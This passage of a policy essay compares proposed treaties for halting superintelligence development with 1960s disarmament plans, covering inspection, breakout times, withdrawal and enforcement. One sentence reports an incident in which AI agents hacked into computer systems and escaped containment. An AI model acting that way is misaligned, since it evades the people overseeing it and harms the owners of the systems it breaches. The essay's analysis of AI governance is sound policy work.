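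*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* avoids this problem. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and shares much of its wording with the MIRI agreement. But its 15-member council, which includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, approves challenge inspections by majority vote, so no single country could stop one.

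The MIRI draft has no equivalent of the UN peace force. Instead, any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project could take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres. These are meant as a last resort, after sanctions and appeals to the Security Council, and other parties promise not to retaliate. The treaty's own council would review each action afterwards, but since it decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. A country that failed to get an inspection could still decide that its evidence was good enough and attack.

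### The wartime coalition

*The Coalition* (MIRI, 2025) treats arms treaties as useful precedents for particular steps in MIRI's plan but as unsatisfactory analogies for the whole. The treaties do not explain why rivals would accept the sacrifices of a halt or whether those rivals would keep to it for decades. Non-proliferation also fits poorly because it tries to keep a dangerous technology out of the wrong hands while letting others advance, whereas MIRI wants to stop everyone, including the superpowers.

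MIRI prefers the analogy of a wartime coalition. Britain and the United States joined the Soviet Union against Hitler, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. Such allies accept enormous costs. The United States spent more than 40 percent of its GDP on the Second World War at the war's peak. They also plan for the peace, as the Allies did when they designed a new financial system at Bretton Woods. MIRI concedes that critics could object that the threat from superintelligence is not clear, external or possible to defeat.

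The analogy with the wartime alliance helps explain why rivals would cooperate on AI, but it is much less useful on how they would inspect one another. Churchill wanted Stalin to have more tanks, so he had no need to check that Stalin was keeping below a limit. In an AI halt, the danger would come partly from the members' own laboratories, so the allies would also have reason to suspect one another. The United States and the Soviet Union were in that position in 1961, when both feared nuclear war and each feared the other's weapons.

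Finke also expects a shared fear to make inspection acceptable, and quotes Kennedy's warning to the UN General Assembly in September 1961 that mankind must end war or "war will put an end to mankind". Finke argues that states accepted nuclear inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty because leaders believed this. But Kennedy used that speech to present the American plan for general and complete disarmament, which Finke does not mention. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had the most to fear, never agreed on inspecting each other's arsenals under that plan, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. The quotation is better evidence that leaders can believe in a common danger and still refuse inspection.

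### How a halt would end

General and complete disarmament was meant to be permanent. A few writers on AI also want permanent limits, and Finke cites Anthony Aguirre as one who would never allow certain levels of capability. Most AI proposals are for a temporary halt, so somebody has to decide when it ends.

Arms treaties offer little help in deciding when an AI treaty should end. Finke surveyed agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement on climate change, including START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. None sets out conditions under which the whole treaty would end. They mainly explain how a dissatisfied state can leave.

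Finke compares several ways of deciding when to relax a limit on compute. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it may arrive while AI is still dangerous, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. Progress in safety research would be a better guide to the danger, but governments would struggle to agree on how much was enough. Finke proposes a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for lifting it. The parties would have to agree to those conditions, and if they could not, they could extend the limit by two years or end it.

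Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions of their own for ending the halt, including a research field with years of success in making AI safe, but leave the details open. Their agreement has no end date, and loosening it requires the consent of both the United States and China. Either country could therefore prolong the halt indefinitely, perhaps because it expected to lose the race that would follow. Under Finke's plan, a country that wanted to resume could reject every proposed condition and wait for the halt to expire. The drafts of 1962 differed in a similar way, since the Soviet draft set a fixed timetable while the American draft gave the great powers a veto over each new stage.

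The two proposals also differ greatly on withdrawal. Finke would let a country leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Four months is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice, during which the departing country must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still face military action afterwards, so few governments would regard this as much of a right to leave.

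A temporary halt would require states to destroy much less than disarmament would have, so it would be easier to reverse. Under the plans of 1962, a fully disarmed state would have had to rebuild its missiles before it could threaten anyone. Data centres would keep running existing AI models under the MIRI draft. If its owner expelled the inspectors, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ ceiling in under three hours and complete a run a hundred times larger in about twelve days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk of such a breakout, meaning a rapid return to the forbidden capability. They estimate that dismantling the chips and the industry that makes them might lengthen the time needed for a breakout to a decade or more, but they did not propose this because the world would lose the use of the AI it already has.

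## Do the reasons disarmament failed apply to AI?

### Inspection and secrecy

The Soviet Union refused to let inspectors check the weapons it kept, partly because the inspectors would learn where to aim. Large data centres are already hard to hide because they contain thousands of chips, use a great deal of power and cooling, and depend on a small number of chip factories. An inspector who confirms that one exists therefore reveals very little.

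Checking what a data centre is doing could expose military secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a treaty under which the United States and China must declare every training run above a certain size. To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are working on. The answers would also show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and which sites do secret military work, since one cluster may serve both customers and intelligence agencies.

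Daley argues that better monitoring could make agreement harder. Even a series of brief reports could reveal how often a company runs experiments, and a rival could store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. A government that feared this would release less data. The other side would then have more doubts and ask for more access, which would increase the first government's fear.

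Science cannot settle how much doubt about compliance is acceptable. Daley notes that the proposals in 1963 for three or seven inspections a year were political judgments. Opponents of a full test ban also had a real technical worry, since a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. They assumed this would be easy, while supporters of the ban stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep it secret. Daley expects a similar argument over how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to detect.

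Chips could use cryptography to report how much computing they had done without revealing what it was for, an option negotiators lacked in 1962. Researchers have measured and reduced the leakage of secrets in six limited verification tasks, but Daley says nobody knows whether such methods would work against a determined state. They also would not remove the military worry, because a register of data centres would also give attackers a list of targets. Ukrainian drones have already damaged three data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex, according to *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026).

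Suppose a country owns a million advanced chips and hides 1 percent of them. The 10,000 hidden chips would fill 625 clusters of 16, the largest size that MIRI's draft leaves unsupervised. If they were H100s working together perfectly, they would reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. If spreading the work over so many sites wasted 90 percent of their capacity, they would need about twelve days.

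This gap is serious, but less dangerous than it would have been with missiles. Under complete disarmament, a few hidden missiles would have been decisive because the honest side would have had none. If a treaty monitors chips instead of destroying them, a country with a million chips could resume work with a hundred times as many as a rival that had hidden 10,000, provided it noticed the cheating in time.

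### Who gains from a treaty

In 1962 neither superpower would accept cuts that left it at a disadvantage partway through. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, object to an AI treaty on similar grounds. They think China wants one because it is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so slowing everyone down would help it catch up. They also expect that American companies would obey the treaty because it would be law, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. They would rather deny China chips and chip-making tools and develop AI as fast as possible.

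They also argue that verification is impossible, since the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They say that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument. The objection is a good one against a treaty on how states use AI. It is much weaker against a limit on training, because inspectors would measure computing power and would not need to know what a model was for.

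Their own policy also depends on tracking chips, which they show works badly now. Singapore has charged three men over servers containing restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations have sought access to such chips through cloud services. But even imperfectly enforced export controls slow a rival down, whereas an imperfectly enforced ban could give the rival the lead.

Mahmood argues that every bilateral treaty on strategic arms came either between equals or after one side had decided it could not win. American companies are perhaps six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and according to Mahmood, American policymakers want to extend the lead by up to two years before they negotiate, so that China accepts a deal for fear of a worse one later. That might work, but it would make the situation less like 1961 and more like 1946, when Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan.

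Supporters of a treaty reply that nobody wins a race that ends in catastrophe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes two blocs that can either race or keep to an agreement. If one cheats and the other quickly finds out, the race resumes. The cheater gains a slightly better chance of winning, but both lose the safety the agreement gave them.

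Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the race is. In a rough calculation, victory is worth 100, the present balance of power 50, and both defeat and catastrophe nothing. If racing carries no danger, cheating is worthwhile whenever it gives a country any advantage. If a race has a 25 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, cheating is worthwhile only for a country with at least a two-in-three chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided. At 75 percent it is never worthwhile, because even certain victory would be worth only 25. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses 25 and 75 percent as its lower and upper figures for the danger of unrestrained development. Governments that disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about whether the treaty is worth keeping.

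*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion by comparing AI with nuclear deterrence. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, and D the damage from retaliation if it does not. Leaving aside the cost of the strike itself, attacking is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than (1 − π)D/π. This threshold rises with D, so more destructive retaliation gives each side more reason to wait. When π is 10 percent, for example, the prize must be worth more than nine times the damage. In the paper's model of an AI race, D drops out of the calculation because a country that waits does nothing to prevent catastrophe, since its rival may cause the same one.

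That seems right for a country acting alone. But a verified treaty is meant to make each side's restraint depend on the other's, so the model is better at explaining why nobody wants to stop first than why two countries could not stop together.

Leaders would also have to believe in the danger before anyone had seen it. Nuclear treaties came after Hiroshima, but a ban on superintelligence has to come before anyone builds it. Governments have banned things in advance, as when they agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, but they gave up little by doing so. Smaller AI incidents may at least provide some warning. Mahmood attributes the call by several AI company heads in September 2026 for slower development partly to an incident in which AI agents hacked into computer systems and escaped containment. Even a clear demonstration might not be enough, since both superpowers knew what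 nuclear weapons could do when the Geneva talks failed.

### Rearmament

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1962 that states would still depend on deterrence after total disarmament, because "nothing can erase the memory of weapons and how to build them" (quoted in *Fewer Nukes Could Make the World Less Safe*, 2016). He returned to the argument in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), when nuclear abolition became popular again. He wrote that what matters is how many weapons each government could build and how soon. The United States took about five years to make its first two bombs, but India might now need only a few weeks, and Schelling noted that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator.

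Schelling expected every former nuclear power to keep plans ready for rebuilding its arsenal and for attacking the other side's bomb factories. The first to rebuild could strike or threaten everyone else. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?* adds that a country that expected to rebuild slowly would have reason to start early in a crisis, which could set off the race it feared.

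In a reply, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation doubts that the urge to strike first would be irresistible. Other critics are not convinced that a government could hide bomb material in a refrigerator, because it would surround the material with guards and fences that satellites might notice.

A trained AI model is much easier to hide than plutonium because it is a file that fits on a few hard drives. Thousands of researchers also know how to build one, so a country that broke out of a halt would start with the best methods and models that existed when the halt began. But it would still need chips, which nobody can copy like a file and few factories can make. For AI, Schelling's question is therefore mostly about who has the most chips and can put them to work first.

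Gan models what happens if countries keep adding chips during a pause. In the model, computing power doubles every six months and research speed grows with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. At the start of the pause, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch a leader that had stopped. After two years of the pause, it would need only 5.74 months, even though both sides had complied and nobody's AI models had improved.

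The leader then has less time to notice and respond, so it has to pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months.

| Gan's example | How long both sides still gain from the pause |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 18.9 months |
| Both sides also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
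| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

Gan assumed most of the inputs, so the exact dates mean little. The direction of the results matters more, because it suggests that a halt should limit the number of chips as well as their use. Gan applies the test to a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a research group, for a pause from 2035 to 2040, but none of the cases in the table lasts that long.

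The model also complicates Mahmood's point about equals. If the lagging country had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Equal powers might therefore have more trouble keeping an AI treaty, even if they found it easier to sign.

### Enforcement

In Gan's model, each country punishes cheating by restarting its own development, so the treaty needs no army to enforce it. The 1962 American disarmament plan, by contrast, required a UN force that no state could challenge. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, had already asked whether an international authority policing a disarmed world would be credible, or would itself be open to surprise attack.

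Since 2023, some opponents of an AI pause have objected that a global authority strong enough to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny. Their worry becomes more plausible as computing gets cheaper, because enforcement would require more intrusive inspections. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a cluster that costs $500,000 today would cost about $31,000 in ten years, and inspectors would have to search ordinary offices for it.

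Even so, stopping one technology should take much less power than abolishing armies. States would keep their armed forces and could resist an inspectorate that went too far. Daley expects national agencies, cloud companies and chip makers to do much of the work, and proposes punishing violations with closer inspection or a loss of market access. The controls on research in MIRI's draft look more like the tyranny that critics fear, because they cover what people study and where they work. The draft also lets individual states bomb data centres, so war is probably a greater danger than tyranny.

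Arms control has usually had too little enforcement. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, studied 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. This record should somewhat reassure anyone worried about an all-powerful inspectorate, though a halt on AI would interfere with much more civilian work than most of those agreements did.

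### Agreement in principle

Washington and Beijing have begun with general statements, as Washington and Moscow did. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The name is less ambitious than it sounds, because the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

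The US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but they did not discuss a definition. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chip exports to China.

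The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As of 28 November, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

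Human involvement may not mean much in practice. Wan and colleagues describe an American missile strike on 28 February 2026 that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, where the authorities recorded 168 deaths. The likely cause was old data in an AI targeting system, which still classified the school as part of a military compound. People were involved in the targeting decision, but they effectively deferred to the system.

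The McCloy–Zorin statement at least described an inspection organisation, whereas the reports from Shenzhen mention no inspectors. That hardly matters for a communication channel, since the 1963 hotline needed none, but to limit development the two governments would have to work out inspection almost from scratch.

### A ban or smaller steps

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a compromise between a ban and unrestricted development. AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. This is rather like the staged disarmament of 1961 in reverse, and somebody would again have to decide when a stage was complete. They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Daley notes that reasoning models can gain new abilities without new training by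 using more computing power when they answer, and perplexity might miss these gains.

Companies are also free to abandon voluntary limits. Mahmood makes this complaint about the White House accord on AI of 29 September, which proposes internal controls and outside audits but does not legally bind its signatories.

Declaring training runs, as Daley suggests, would be another modest step. Each side could go on developing AI but would get some warning of what the other was doing. This would appeal most to countries that expected any lead to be temporary. A country that thought a short lead could give it lasting dominance would have little reason to announce its plans.

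The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) presents a new initiative whose organisers want governments, companies and security experts to shape AI together before today's choices limit their later options. Wan and colleagues would let willing states go first on military AI. They point to the ban on cluster munitions, which its supporters negotiated with a two-year deadline and without a veto. The ban attracted 111 signatories, though not the United States, Russia or China.

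A treaty without the major powers suits cluster munitions better than superintelligence. Each country that gives up cluster bombs makes some civilians safer, whatever the others do. A halt on superintelligence without the United States and China would leave out the two countries most likely to build it.

Smaller steps can work despite more cheating than a ban can. A country that hides 1 percent of its chips gains little while its rivals are still developing AI, but it may gain a great deal if they have stopped for years. Whether smaller steps are worth taking depends on how AI becomes dangerous. If the danger grows gradually, each limit gives governments time to learn from mistakes. If MIRI is right that superintelligence built with current methods would end in catastrophe, a series of rising limits could lead to the same catastrophe more slowly.

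The 1963 test ban was a partial agreement that left out the hardest part, underground testing, which the nuclear powers continued for decades. An AI agreement could easily have a similar gap if it covered the large data centres that satellites can see but left out small clusters and better algorithms.
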